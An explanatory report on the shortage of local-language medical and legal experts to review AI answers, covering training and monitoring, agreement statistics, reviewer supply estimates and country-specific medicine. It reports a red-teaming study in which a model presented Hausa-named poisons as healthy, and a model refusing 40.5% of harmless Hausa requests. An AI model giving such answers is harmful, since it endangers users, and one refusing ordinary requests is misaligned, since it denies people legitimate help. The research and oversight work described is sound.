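# The supply of local-language, medical and legal experts for AI oversight

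## What expert review does for a model, and what makes a reviewer local

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. That training makes it fluent but does not make its answers true or safe, so developers have people judge the answers and use the judgments to change the model or decide whether to release it. A reviewer is anyone who judges a model's output for training, testing or monitoring. Almost any careful reader can review an answer about cooking, but reviewing one about a drug dose or an eviction notice requires professional training and the ability to read the language in which the person asked.

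People now ask models medical and legal questions in hundreds of languages and under every health and legal system, but most of the people who can judge the answers work in English and a few other languages. This makes oversight, which means finding out how a model behaves and correcting it, harder because developers can correct only the errors that somebody notices.

### Where human judgment enters

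Experts first shape a model by writing example answers. A reviewer reads a user's question and either writes the reply the model should give or corrects a draft, and the developer trains the model to imitate the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors did this for conversations about mental health.

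In a language with few datasets, the work often starts from English. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset into Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and Niger, and had people correct 3,000 of them. The editors fixed the grammar, adjusted the level of formality and replaced Western organisations and scenarios with realistic local ones. Machine translation softens harmful language, so they also had to restore it, because a model learns very little from a harmful example that reads as harmless.

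Preference training usually comes next, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The reviewer sees two or more answers to the same question and picks the best one. Some developers train a second model to predict these picks and use its predictions as a reward. Others adjust the original model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model.

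A reviewer's choice between two answers carries less information than an example, because it shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. Lemofouet and colleagues ran into this problem when they added preference training to a model already trained on the 3,000 corrected examples. Refusals of harmless Hausa requests fell from 40.5% to 11%, but among the model's refusals of harmful requests, the share written in poor Hausa rose from about two-thirds to about 95%.

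Specialists rarely have time to judge every answer that training generates, so developers use a small number of expert judgments to guide automated grading. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) describe an example from the investment company Vanguard in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Experts graded roughly 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explained each grade. The team turned the explanations into a rubric, a marking scheme with four weighted criteria, and gave it to a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output. The judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and these scores are halved and added up by weight to give a number between 0 and 1. The team combined that number with an automatic measure of search quality to produce the training reward. Training used eight rewrites per question and a training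 set of 79,000 questions.

Before training, the team confirmed that the judge ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had. But the check used the same small sample, so it would miss any blind spot the experts shared, and that blind spot would affect every later score. The approach is spreading in medicine too. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses for OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and researchers turn their comments into rubrics and evaluation criteria.

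In a safety test before release, the reviewer judges the model's answers to deliberately hard questions. The developer uses a score based on these judgments to decide whether to release the model, retrain it or add safeguards. OpenAI had clinicians review more than 1,800 responses in this way, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than an older model gave.

A score can mislead badly when nobody reads the answers behind it. The untrained model in the Hausa study refused all 500 harmful prompts, a perfect result on paper. Yet 96.2% of those refusals were of low quality, and often the model had simply failed to engage with the Hausa at all. A model that can barely write Hausa will not write dangerous Hausa either. (Even this correction rests mostly on a model judge, Google's Gemini, with the researchers inspecting some answers themselves.)

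Because model judges now do so much of the grading, reviewers also check the judges. The reviewer grades a sample of the same answers, and the developer computes the discrepancy rate, the share on which judge and human disagree. A high rate is a reason to rewrite the rubric or to stop using the judge for that kind of question. Publishing separate automated and human scores is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable. OpenAI's automated test rated a new model's behaviour as compliant in 92% of difficult mental-health conversations, against 27% for its predecessor, while clinicians found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than a different, older model. Both results favour the new model, but they use different baselines, so they can't be used to calculate a discrepancy rate.

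After release, there are too many messages for people to read. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, and OpenAI tracks them with automated monitors, which flagged 71% fewer responses for possible factual errors after two months of changes. Reviewers mostly help define what the monitors should flag, and at best they see a sample of the flagged responses. Rare problems are harder to monitor in a small language. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a language with 100,000 messages a week would have about ten such messages, and someone who reads the language would have to separate them from the false alarms.

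### How far reviewers agree

A reviewer's verdict is of little use if another qualified person would reverse it. The simplest check is percentage agreement, which is how often two reviewers give the same verdict on the same answers. Clinicians judging ChatGPT's mental-health responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Such a figure is hard to interpret by itself, because two people who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance.

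Cohen's kappa measures how much two reviewers agree, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two pharmacists review the same 100 answers, and each marks 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They agree on 84 safe answers and 4 unsafe ones, so observed agreement is 0.88. If they had marked answers at random in those proportions, their expected agreement would have been 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Despite agreeing on 88% of answers overall, the pharmacists agreed on only 4 of the 16 that at least one of them marked unsafe. If each had instead marked half the answers unsafe, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

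Published agreement values vary considerably with what people had to decide. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, averaged 0.80 to 0.83 when sorting papers by topic and by whether they covered or named particular languages, which are fairly factual matters. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, scored the design of test sets from 0 to 2. They gave identical marks only 51% of the time, though they came within a point of each other 92% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.43. Agreement can also be higher in a small language than in a large one. In one group of hate-speech datasets that Mustafa and Wu discuss, annotators scored 0.633 in Bodo, a small language of north-eastern India, and 0.366 in English,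 on a relative of kappa for several raters.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since two people with the same gap in their training will make the same mistakes and still have an excellent kappa. And measuring agreement requires at least two qualified people, who are already hard to find for many combinations of language and profession.

### Language, profession and current practice

A local expert is a reviewer who knows the language, has the professional training, and understands current local practice or law. A case from Hausa shows why it helps to consider these three requirements separately.

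Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, got the model to present two household poisons as good for human health. The model described *shinkafar bera* (literally "rat's rice"), a rodenticide made from aluminium phosphide, as a kind of locust, and *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide, as the leaves of a tree. In a survey of 61 people, 98% knew both substances to be toxic, and the rest did not recognise the names. Inuwa-Dutse was trying to make the model fail, so the result shows a kind of error the model can make but not how often an ordinary user would meet it.

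A pharmacist in Kano might ask a model, in Hausa, what to do about a customer who swallowed *shinkafar bera* an hour ago and feels well.

A toxicologist in London who doesn't know Hausa would read the model's answer in machine translation. If the software has translated the name word for word, she sees a question about rice and a reassuring reply. Although she knows a great deal about aluminium phosphide, she has no way of telling that it is involved.

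A Hausa-speaking schoolteacher would reject that reply at once. The teacher is a bilingual generalist, who reads the language well but lacks training in the relevant profession. If the model instead named the poison correctly but advised the customer to wait at home as long as he felt well, the teacher would have no grounds to object. A pharmacist would object because aluminium phosphide releases a toxic gas in the stomach, and feeling well after an hour does not mean he is safe.

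A Hausa-speaking pharmacist who left Nigeria fifteen years ago would catch both errors. But she might still pass an answer that sends the customer to a poison line that no longer operates, or a hospital that cannot treat him. She also may not know whether the packets traders now sell under that name still contain the same chemical. Someone working in a Kano pharmacy could settle all of this in a few minutes.

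Developers record this last kind of failure. OpenAI's physicians mark "not tailoring to local healthcare context" as a fault, along with missed warning signs. Current local knowledge probably matters even more in law, because a single amendment can make a correct answer wrong overnight.

A developer therefore needs reviewers for each language–domain pair, meaning one language combined with one professional field, such as medicine in Hausa. A single pair may need several sets of reviewers, because speakers of one language can live under different systems. Hausa speakers, for example, live in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana, which have separate health systems and laws.

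### Low-resource languages, and what exactly is scarce

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few datasets, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviews 150 papers that use the term and finds limited agreement on its meaning. Some papers use it to mean a lack of data, while others refer to money and political history, missing software, a shortage of speakers or researchers, or communities with little say in what engineers build for them.

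Text is the easiest of these to count. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (21 August 2026) compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The longer analysis behind that comparison, *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), adds that English supplies a disproportionate share of the high-quality text used to build leading models.

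The shortage is extreme in Africa. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a widely used collection of more than four billion non-English web documents. Russian makes up 13.3% of it and French about 7%. All African languages together make up less than 0.5%, even with Moroccan Arabic and Afrikaans included, which are among the best supplied. Of Wikipedia's 341 active editions, 53 are in African languages.

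Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource even though it has about 230 million native speakers, which makes it the standard example of why a language's resources can't be inferred from its number of speakers. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that how much text a language has online reflects who had computers early and which languages institutions favoured.

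Bengali also shows that a language can be shorter of one kind of resource than another. Mustafa and Wu distinguish between a lack of text, a lack of test sets and a lack of institutions, which includes a lack of capacity to label data. Bengali is short of text, but it is better supplied with test sets than most such languages. For one test set, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand on matters such as etiquette during power cuts. Much of sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia has almost nothing comparable. Of the 27 safety test sets in Mustafa and Wu's review, seven focus mainly on low-resource languages.

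Safety research also concentrates on English. Yong and colleagues examined papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which they chose as the most linguistically diverse venues in the field. Their yearly counts add up to 169 papers on English alone and 49 on everything else, so about 78% were English-only. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English. They describe the gap as growing, and it did grow in absolute terms, from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the English-only share varied between roughly 73% and 86% with no clear trend. About half of the English-only papers never name the language studied.

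More text would not by itself supply judgments. A developer can collect web pages with software, but a person has to make each choice between answers that goes into preference data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists the shortage of preference data from native speakers among the reasons safety training holds up less well outside English. The papers that Nigatu and colleagues read do treat people as a resource, but they mention native speakers, linguists and language-technology researchers, not doctors, pharmacists or lawyers.

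## How many qualified reviewers a language and a profession can supply

A language can have millions of speakers, and a country thousands of doctors, and still only a handful of people may be able to review a medical answer in that language. A reviewer has to meet several conditions at once, and each condition shrinks the pool. A rough estimate multiplies them:

pool = professionals in the field × share able to work in the language × share with current local practice × share available

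Available people are those whom the developer can reach, who want the work and whose jobs leave them time for it.

If a country has 2,000 doctors, 30% of them can work in a particular language, 80% of those have current local practice, and 2% of those are available, the pool is 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 9.6, or about ten people. These numbers are illustrative, and the share who are available is the hardest to know. If it were 1%, the pool would be about five.

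Multiplying overall shares like this assumes that they are independent, for example that a doctor who speaks the language is as likely to be available as one who doesn't. That could be badly wrong. Doctors who use the language every day may work in understaffed rural clinics and have the least spare time, and those who answer a recruiter's email fastest may have moved abroad and lost touch with local practice. The estimate could also be too low, if people who care about a language are keener to improve models in it. The pool in the example could be anywhere from zero to 40, because 40 of the 2,000 doctors are available and anywhere from none to all of them might meet the other two conditions. For a real estimate, a developer has to measure each share among people who already meet the earlier conditions.

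Some recruitment platforms let customers count such overlaps. On Prolific, which finds participants for online studies, a researcher can filter by fluent language, employment and country of residence and see how many active members match. The site hides any count below five. Prolific tells researchers to expect responses from 40% to 50% of eligible people, so ten matches would yield four or five reviewers. Members report most of these details themselves, so a match doesn't prove that someone is a doctor.

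A well-funded developer can find at least a few experts for many combinations of language and field at once. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of knowledge about Indian culture for which the company and its partners found 261 experts to cover 12 languages and 10 fields. That is about two experts for each of the 120 combinations, if they were spread evenly. The fields included law and ethics but not medicine. The experts also had to know English, which presumably ruled some people out.

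### How many hours a pair needs

The work that reviewers have to do is easier to estimate than their number:

hours = pairs × items × reviewers per item × minutes per item ÷ 60

An item is one answer to review. A developer needs more items to rule out rarer failures, and the statistical rule of three gives the number.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a share *p* of the questions people ask. If a developer picks *n* of those questions at random, the chance of seeing no unsafe answer at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is large, a clean result is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

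(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If 300 items produce no failures, the upper bound is therefore near 1%. A bound of 0.1% would take 3,000 items.

With a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, which is 1.6% for 300 items, and a 1% bound then requires about 475 items. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every unsafe answer. If they catch only 70%, a clean result on 300 items supports a bound of about 1.4%. The questions have to resemble what people really ask, because a clean result on easy questions is weak evidence about hard ones.

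Reviewing 300 items in one field and one language takes 100 hours if two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every item. Fifty languages and five fields make 250 such combinations, which would take 25,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for a dozen people. Even at $100 an hour, this would cost $2.5 million, which a large developer could afford.

Ten minutes may be too short. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of how to grade translations, professional translators took a median of 14 minutes per passage, while less specialised assessors took five. At 14 minutes, a pair would take 140 hours and the whole programme 35,000. Checking a drug dose or a statute could well take longer than checking a translation, but the programme would still be affordable if the total doubled.

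The trouble is that no single dozen people could do the work. Each of the 250 pairs needs its own reviewers, and money budgeted for Hausa pharmacy can't buy hours from Finnish lawyers. If ten people share a pair's 100 hours, each does ten. But a new model needs a new review, because the bound applies only to the model that produced the answers. If five developers each release four models a year, they need 2,000 hours from the same pair. Ten people could manage that at about four hours a week each. Three people would have to do 13 hours a week alongside their jobs, more than the 5 to 10 hours that most contributors give to one large AI-training platform, according to its recruitment page, Outlier's *Fluent in Gujarati?*

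A 1% bound takes 300 items whether 200,000 people speak the language or 200 million. At $100 an hour, the 100 hours of review cost $10,000 for each pair of language and profession, which is five cents per speaker in the small language and a two-hundredth of a cent in the large one. A small language therefore costs as much to check as a large one, but it usually has fewer professionals and brings in less revenue. The cost can rise further when a language is spoken in several countries. Hausa medicine needs 300 hours instead of 100 if the developer wants the same assurance separately for Nigeria, Niger and Ghana.

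### The annotation scarcity paradox

Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, has given a name to the mismatch between what developers can build and what people can check. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, argues that the capacity to produce language models has outgrown the "human infrastructure" needed to evaluate them. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language, and annotation is the labelling or grading of text by people.)

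The argument starts with the years 2014 to 2018, when researchers hoped that methods carried over from English could replace detailed work on each language. From 2019 to 2022 they built large tests covering many languages at once, and scores became the measure of progress even where speakers had little part in designing the tests. Since 2023, models have mostly written free text, which older automatic scores measure poorly. Judging whether such text is true, safe and appropriate takes deep knowledge of the language and culture. Few people have that knowledge, and those who do often get low pay, little credit and no control over the data they produce.

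Marivate's work is a narrative review, for which the author chose representative papers rather than searching the literature exhaustively. Most of the evidence comes from the African research community, to which Marivate belongs. Marivate acknowledges this, expects similar patterns in other regions and invites researchers there to contest the claim.

The review collects these counts of language coverage:

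| Region | Languages | Languages covered | What counts as coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | fewer than 80 | any NLP benchmark |
| South-East Asia | about 1,300 | 36 | the SEACrowd project |
| South Asia | about 800 | 29 | the IndicGenBench test |
| Americas (Indigenous languages) | over 1,000 | fewer than 25 | Indigenous-language benchmarks combined |

Less than 4% of languages are covered in every region. The two Asian figures each come from a single project, so they probably understate what exists. The share of people covered is much higher, because these figures count a language with 500 speakers the same as one with 50 million. For Africa, Marivate adds that at least 150 languages have some speech recognition and 20 have a language model built for the region.

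None of these figures is a count of reviewers. A language may have no benchmark because nobody can grade the answers, or because nobody paid for one. Marivate's definition of the paradox covers both causes, since it includes community participation and control over data as well as the availability of annotators. The difference matters to a developer, who can fix a lack of funding much faster than a lack of doctors.

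Marivate discusses using item response theory, a method from educational testing, when reviewers are scarce. It estimates how well each question separates strong models from weak ones, so that reviewers can focus on the most informative questions. The method first needs a fair number of human judgments, which the least-resourced languages lack. It is also better suited to comparing models than to bounding a failure rate, because the chosen questions are not a random sample and the rule of three therefore does not apply.

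### Missing people or poor recruitment

The languages with the fewest workers on a platform are not always those with the fewest speakers, which suggests that a shortage of speakers is not the main problem. The best published count is in *Beyond Counting Datasets* (Yu, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which lists Prolific's active workers by first language in January 2022. It gives 93,056 for English, 375 for Estonian, 245 for Hindi, 95 for Japanese, 89 for Swahili and 25 for Amharic, and does not include Hausa. Estonian had more workers than Hindi, although it has about a million speakers and Hindi has hundreds of millions.

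These figures are old, and newer ones are hard to find. Yu and colleagues noted that no other platform published such statistics. Prolific has grown since and advertises more than 300,000 participants and 80 languages in *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*, but without a breakdown. Outlier advertises over 900,000 experts and gives no number for any language. There seems to be no public count of AI reviewers by both language and profession.

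Several research teams have struggled to recruit speakers of widely spoken languages. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) describes trying to hire French and Chinese annotators through the platform Figure Eight. The researchers raised the pay, added more countries and relaunched the tasks, but still received almost no responses. For *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), researchers could not recruit Yoruba or Japanese speakers in their countries of birth, so they hired speakers living elsewhere. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports too few Chinese participants on Prolific to balance its samples by education. Japan and China have plenty of educated native speakers, so these failures must come from the platforms' limited reach.

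Payment methods can limit which countries a platform can draw workers from. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) found that Americans and Indians made up over 80% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. This was probably because workers in other countries could receive their earnings only as Amazon gift cards.

Platforms can also overstate supply. Yu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to label product reviews as positive or negative, a trivial task for a native speaker. Workers were right 77% of the time on English reviews and 55% of the time across five other languages, which is barely better than guessing. A third of the workers had pasted in machine translation when asked to translate a sentence themselves. Requiring Amazon's language qualification raised accuracy in German from 48.5% to 95%, but it also reduced supply. After four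 days the team had 40 of the 200 German judgments it wanted and 30 of the 200 Chinese ones. A platform that struggles to supply 200 simple judgments in German is a poor guide to how many German speakers could do the work.

Teams that recruit through local networks find far more speakers than one would expect from the international platforms' numbers. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on the safety of models in African languages, used an African AI community to find three native speakers and a coordinator for each of ten languages, and favoured people with experience in linguistics, annotation or translation. *AfriSwitch* (2026) covers 16 languages and varieties with bilingual transcribers from African platforms, and *MGhana-ST* (2026) used 37 native speakers, all employed by one company, to translate Ghanaian speech.

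Still, these networks may be small. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking project, lists 30 annotators, ten coordinators, three "meta-annotators" and two administrative assistants, exactly the same team structure as *AfriGuard*. The two projects may well share many people. Repeated work would at least let annotators gain experience, which the usual platforms do little to encourage. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) criticises those platforms for paying by the task and rarely connecting annotators with researchers.

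Scarcity is harder to judge from pay, because companies such as Outlier pay what is customary in each worker's country, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Outlier advertises up to $7.50 an hour for Gujarati in India, the same for Telugu (*Bring Your Voice to AI Training*), up to $11 for Malay (*Fluent in Malay?*), up to $20 for Mandarin (*Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*) and up to $30 for Finnish (*Fluent in Finnish?*). English speakers in the United States earn an average of $25, according to Outlier. These rates are only roughly comparable because the jobs differ. For example, *Your Korean Conversational Skills Earn $31/hr While Shaping How AI Speaks Tomorrow* advertises work that involves live role-play with a voice model.

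Workers can earn much less than the advertised rate. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal estimates earning about $4 an hour from Outlier once unpaid training and meetings are included. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that data labellers in Kenya often earn a few dollars a day. Workers there have formed an association to demand better terms.

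Low rates may be enough to attract people who simply know the language. RWS's *AI Data Specialist*, a Kenyan advertisement for Swahili work at $8 an hour, is aimed at students, recent graduates, stay-at-home parents, gig workers and professionals who want flexible hours. A busy specialist would probably ignore it. The *AfriSwitch* team found enough transcribers by paying $10 to $50 an hour, which was above local rates. But it also recruited through African platforms, so its success can't be credited to pay alone. The researchers who raised their rates on Figure Eight found that higher pay helped little when they recruited through the wrong channel.

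Better data would take little effort to produce. *GENDIS* (2026), which used three annotators each from India, Kenya and Nigeria, argues for publishing pay rates instead of just stating that annotators were paid. Many papers don't mention pay or expertise. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a large review of how papers describe their annotators, uses "not reported" as the default category for both.

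### When the work also needs a profession

The African projects show that speakers can be found, but they hired people for their language, not for medical or legal training. Interpreters give a rough idea of how many people can do a job that demands both, because they need specialist vocabulary and must pass an exam, though they don't need a doctor's or a lawyer's judgment.

California has too few court interpreters even though it pays them well. Staff interpreters earn about $95,000 a year on average, and the courts receive about $135 million a year for interpreting. The Judicial Council of California's *California Court Interpreter Workforce Study* (2025) found that the courts generally meet the need only for Spanish interpreters. It attributes the shortage to retirements, distance, hard exams and competition from hospitals and private firms. The Korea Daily's *Korean Court Interpreters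 Shortage Hits California Courts* reports that the state has 54 certified Korean interpreters, down from 60 in 2018, and about 574,000 Korean Americans.

Part of this shortage concerns terms of employment. Between the 2021–22 and 2024–25 financial years, the number of staff interpreters in the courts fell from 799 to 673, while the number of contractors rose from 1,035 to 1,193. Many interpreters evidently still wanted the work but preferred to do it as contractors.

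The number of certified medical interpreters drops even more steeply from one language to the next. The *Annual Report 2024* of NBCMI, which certifies medical interpreters in the United States, lists 2,292 active certificates in Spanish, 100 in Mandarin and 33 in Vietnamese. Only two of the 23 people who took the Vietnamese oral exam that year passed, compared with about half of the Spanish candidates. The exam standard may be part of the problem. The Judicial Council is considering whether prepared candidates can reasonably pass its own exams, and any developer that screens reviewers faces the same choice between a larger pool and a stricter test.

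The evidence suggests that for widely spoken languages, much of the shortage comes from recruitment, pay and organisation. These mostly affect availability, the last term in the supply formula and the quickest to change. In the imaginary country with 2,000 doctors, raising availability from 2% to 10% would enlarge the pool from about ten people to 48. But even if every qualified doctor agreed to help, there would be only 480, and training more would take years. In a country with 20 doctors, the same shares would leave about five who have the language and current local practice, too few to expect even one reviewer at 10% availability.

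## Reviewing medical answers where clinicians are few

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 3 doctors per 10,000 people, compared with an average of 39 in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The relative gap in nurses is smaller. MDLinx, summarising a worldwide study of health workers, gives 14.5 nurses per 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 121.8 in high-income countries, with 3.2 in Chad and 171.7 in Belgium.

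The World Health Organization (WHO) counts almost 30 million nurses. High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but employ 46% of its nurses, according to WHO figures reported by DevelopmentAid. That is roughly 100 nurses per 10,000 people in those countries and 24 everywhere else. WHO expects a global shortage of 11.1 million health workers in 2030 (Abdelaziz, 2026, *WHO report forecasts global shortfall of 11.1 million health workers by 2030*). In 2016 it had projected a shortage of 18 million (WHO, *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*).

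The size of the shortage depends on the level of health coverage used as the target. The study behind the MDLinx figures estimated that moderate coverage requires 23.8 doctors and 64.5 nurses and midwives per 10,000 people, according to ReachMD. By that standard, the world lacks 7.1 million doctors and 23.9 million nurses and midwives, far more than WHO's total.

Madagascar, for example, has 3.3 nurses per 10,000 people, or about 10,000 nurses for a population of roughly 30 million. Nearly everyone speaks Malagasy, so the language share in the supply formula might be 95%. If 80% of the nurses have current local practice and 2% are available, as in the earlier example, the pool of reviewers is 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.02, or about 150 people. The 2% may be optimistic, since each nurse serves about 3,000 people. If Madagascar had doctors at the regional average, the same shares would give a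 pool of about 140. If one doctor in a hundred were a paediatrician, that pool would include only one or two, and a developer who wanted two independent opinions on a child's treatment might not get them.

### How the right answer changes between countries

Much of medicine is the same everywhere, but a good answer also depends on where the patient lives. The same symptoms point to different causes where different diseases are common, and the same disease can look different from place to place when a doctor first sees it. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) note in *AfriMed-QA* that African cancer patients typically seek care much later than patients in Western countries, which changes what the first visit should involve.

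Drugs and guidelines differ too, even between rich countries. Japanese doctors adapted an international test for *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026). They replaced American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones and changed the form of heparin recommended for some patients on warfarin. If they had changed only the drug's name in a marking rule for a question about cough syrup, the rule would have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

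An answer must also suit the person who will carry it out and the distance to the next level of care. Suppose a three-year-old has had a fever of 38.6°C for two days, with no cough, rash or diarrhoea, and is still drinking. A clinical officer in a Nairobi clinic asks a model what to do, and a community health worker in a Rwandan village asks the same question. (Clinical officers deliver much of Kenya's primary care after three years of study and a one-year internship.)

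Malaria is a more likely diagnosis in Rwandan villages than in Nairobi. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,609 questions collected from Rwandan community health workers, of which 1,133 concerned malaria, more than any other named topic. In a trial at clinics in and around Nairobi, Agweyu and colleagues found that only 59 of 9,347 patients received a malaria drug. Neither figure gives the share of fevers that are malaria, but the contrast is large.

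This changes what a test result means. Suppose malaria causes 20% of such fevers in the village and 1% in Nairobi, and a rapid test detects 95% of cases but is also positive in 5% of children without malaria. Among 1,000 feverish village children, 200 have malaria and 190 of them test positive, along with 40 of the other 800. A positive result is therefore right 83% of the time (190 out of 230). Among 1,000 in Nairobi, ten have malaria and nine or ten of them test positive, along with about 50 of the other 990, so a positive result is right only about 16% of the time. The Nairobi answer should also include a question about travel, because a child just back from the Lake Victoria region, where malaria is common, has a risk closer to that of the village children.

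The Nairobi clinic has a laboratory and a pharmacy, so the clinical officer can look for other causes, for example with a urine test. A good answer there would also discourage prescribing antibiotics out of habit. In the trial, more than three-quarters of patients with a fever of 38°C or higher got antibiotics, while fewer than half got proper treatment, which for some meant no antibiotic.

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon et al., 2025) explains that a village health worker can treat only a few common conditions and follows a national decision tree. Advice to order a urine test is useless to her. She needs to know whether to test a sick child for malaria, what dose of the nationally recommended drug to give if the test is positive, and when to refer the child.

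Waiting until tomorrow is riskier for a sick child in a village three hours' walk from a health centre than for one in Nairobi, whose family can go back to a 24-hour clinic if the child gets worse overnight. The answer for the village family should refer the child sooner and list the signs, such as convulsions or refusing to drink, that mean the family should leave at once.

So an answer that recommends a urine test, no antibiotics and a return visit the next day could pass in Nairobi and fail in the village. An answer that recommends a malaria test, with treatment if it is positive and referral if it is negative, could pass in the village, but a Nairobi reviewer would mark it down for accepting a positive result that is probably false without looking for another cause.

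### How researchers have organised expert review

AfriMed-QA was the first large medical test to draw on doctors and students from across Africa. Olatunji and colleagues gathered 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 countries, paying them $5 to $100 an hour. About 10,000 are questions a patient might ask, and most of the rest are exam questions. Contributors had to use African sources rather than American exam-preparation material. GPT-4o, the best of 30 models, answered 79% of the expert multiple-choice questions correctly, about nine points below its score on questions from the American licensing exam.

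Software can mark multiple-choice questions, but people had to judge the free-text answers. For a random sample of 3,000 questions, 58 clinicians and 321 other people gave 37,435 ratings without knowing whether a person or a model had written each answer. Only clinicians with confirmed credentials judged correctness and possible harm, while the others rated relevance, helpfulness and local fit. On average, there were fewer than two clinicians for each of the test's 32 specialties. On patients' questions, both groups preferred the models' answers to the clinicians' answers, which were brief and often left out relevant information. The test was in English, so the results don't show how well the models answer in Hausa or Amharic.

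OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, lets a small panel of doctors cover more answers by having them write the marking criteria instead of grading each answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote criteria for conversations that were mostly generated by a language model. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a model judges whether an answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. If a conversation has criteria worth 10, 5 and −8, an answer that meets the first and the last scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%.

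The 60 countries and 26 specialties make 1,560 combinations, but 262 doctors with one specialty each can cover at most 262 of them. For most combinations, a doctor from another country or specialty set the standard. The early results also showed why averages can mislead. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably. Newer models have since replaced these.

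In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) tested how well HealthBench's criteria apply in Japan, where they work. When they translated the conversations by machine, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.479 in English to 0.446 in Japanese. They then had another model judge what would need changing for Japan, and it flagged about 17% of the conversations and 61% of the criteria. The 61% figure is less precise than it looks, because the counts add up to 5,000, which suggests that the model gave one label to each conversation's whole set of criteria.

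The 2026 JHealthBench-L study used eight Japanese doctors and covered only 79 conversations. A model with web search drafted local versions of the grading criteria, a specialist accepted or changed each one, and two other doctors checked the result. Hisada and colleagues then graded the same answers with the local criteria and with a plain translation. The two versions produced similar rankings of 18 models. But among the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same thing twice. A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but it is a poor way to identify individual unsafe answers.

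The method also saved the doctors a lot of work. Specialists accepted the model's draft for 81% of criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. They might have written something different without a draft, which is one reason for the later checks. The drafts relied on guidelines and package inserts from Japanese agencies and medical societies. In a country that publishes fewer such documents, or publishes them only on paper, a model would have less to work from, so the doctors would have to write more themselves.

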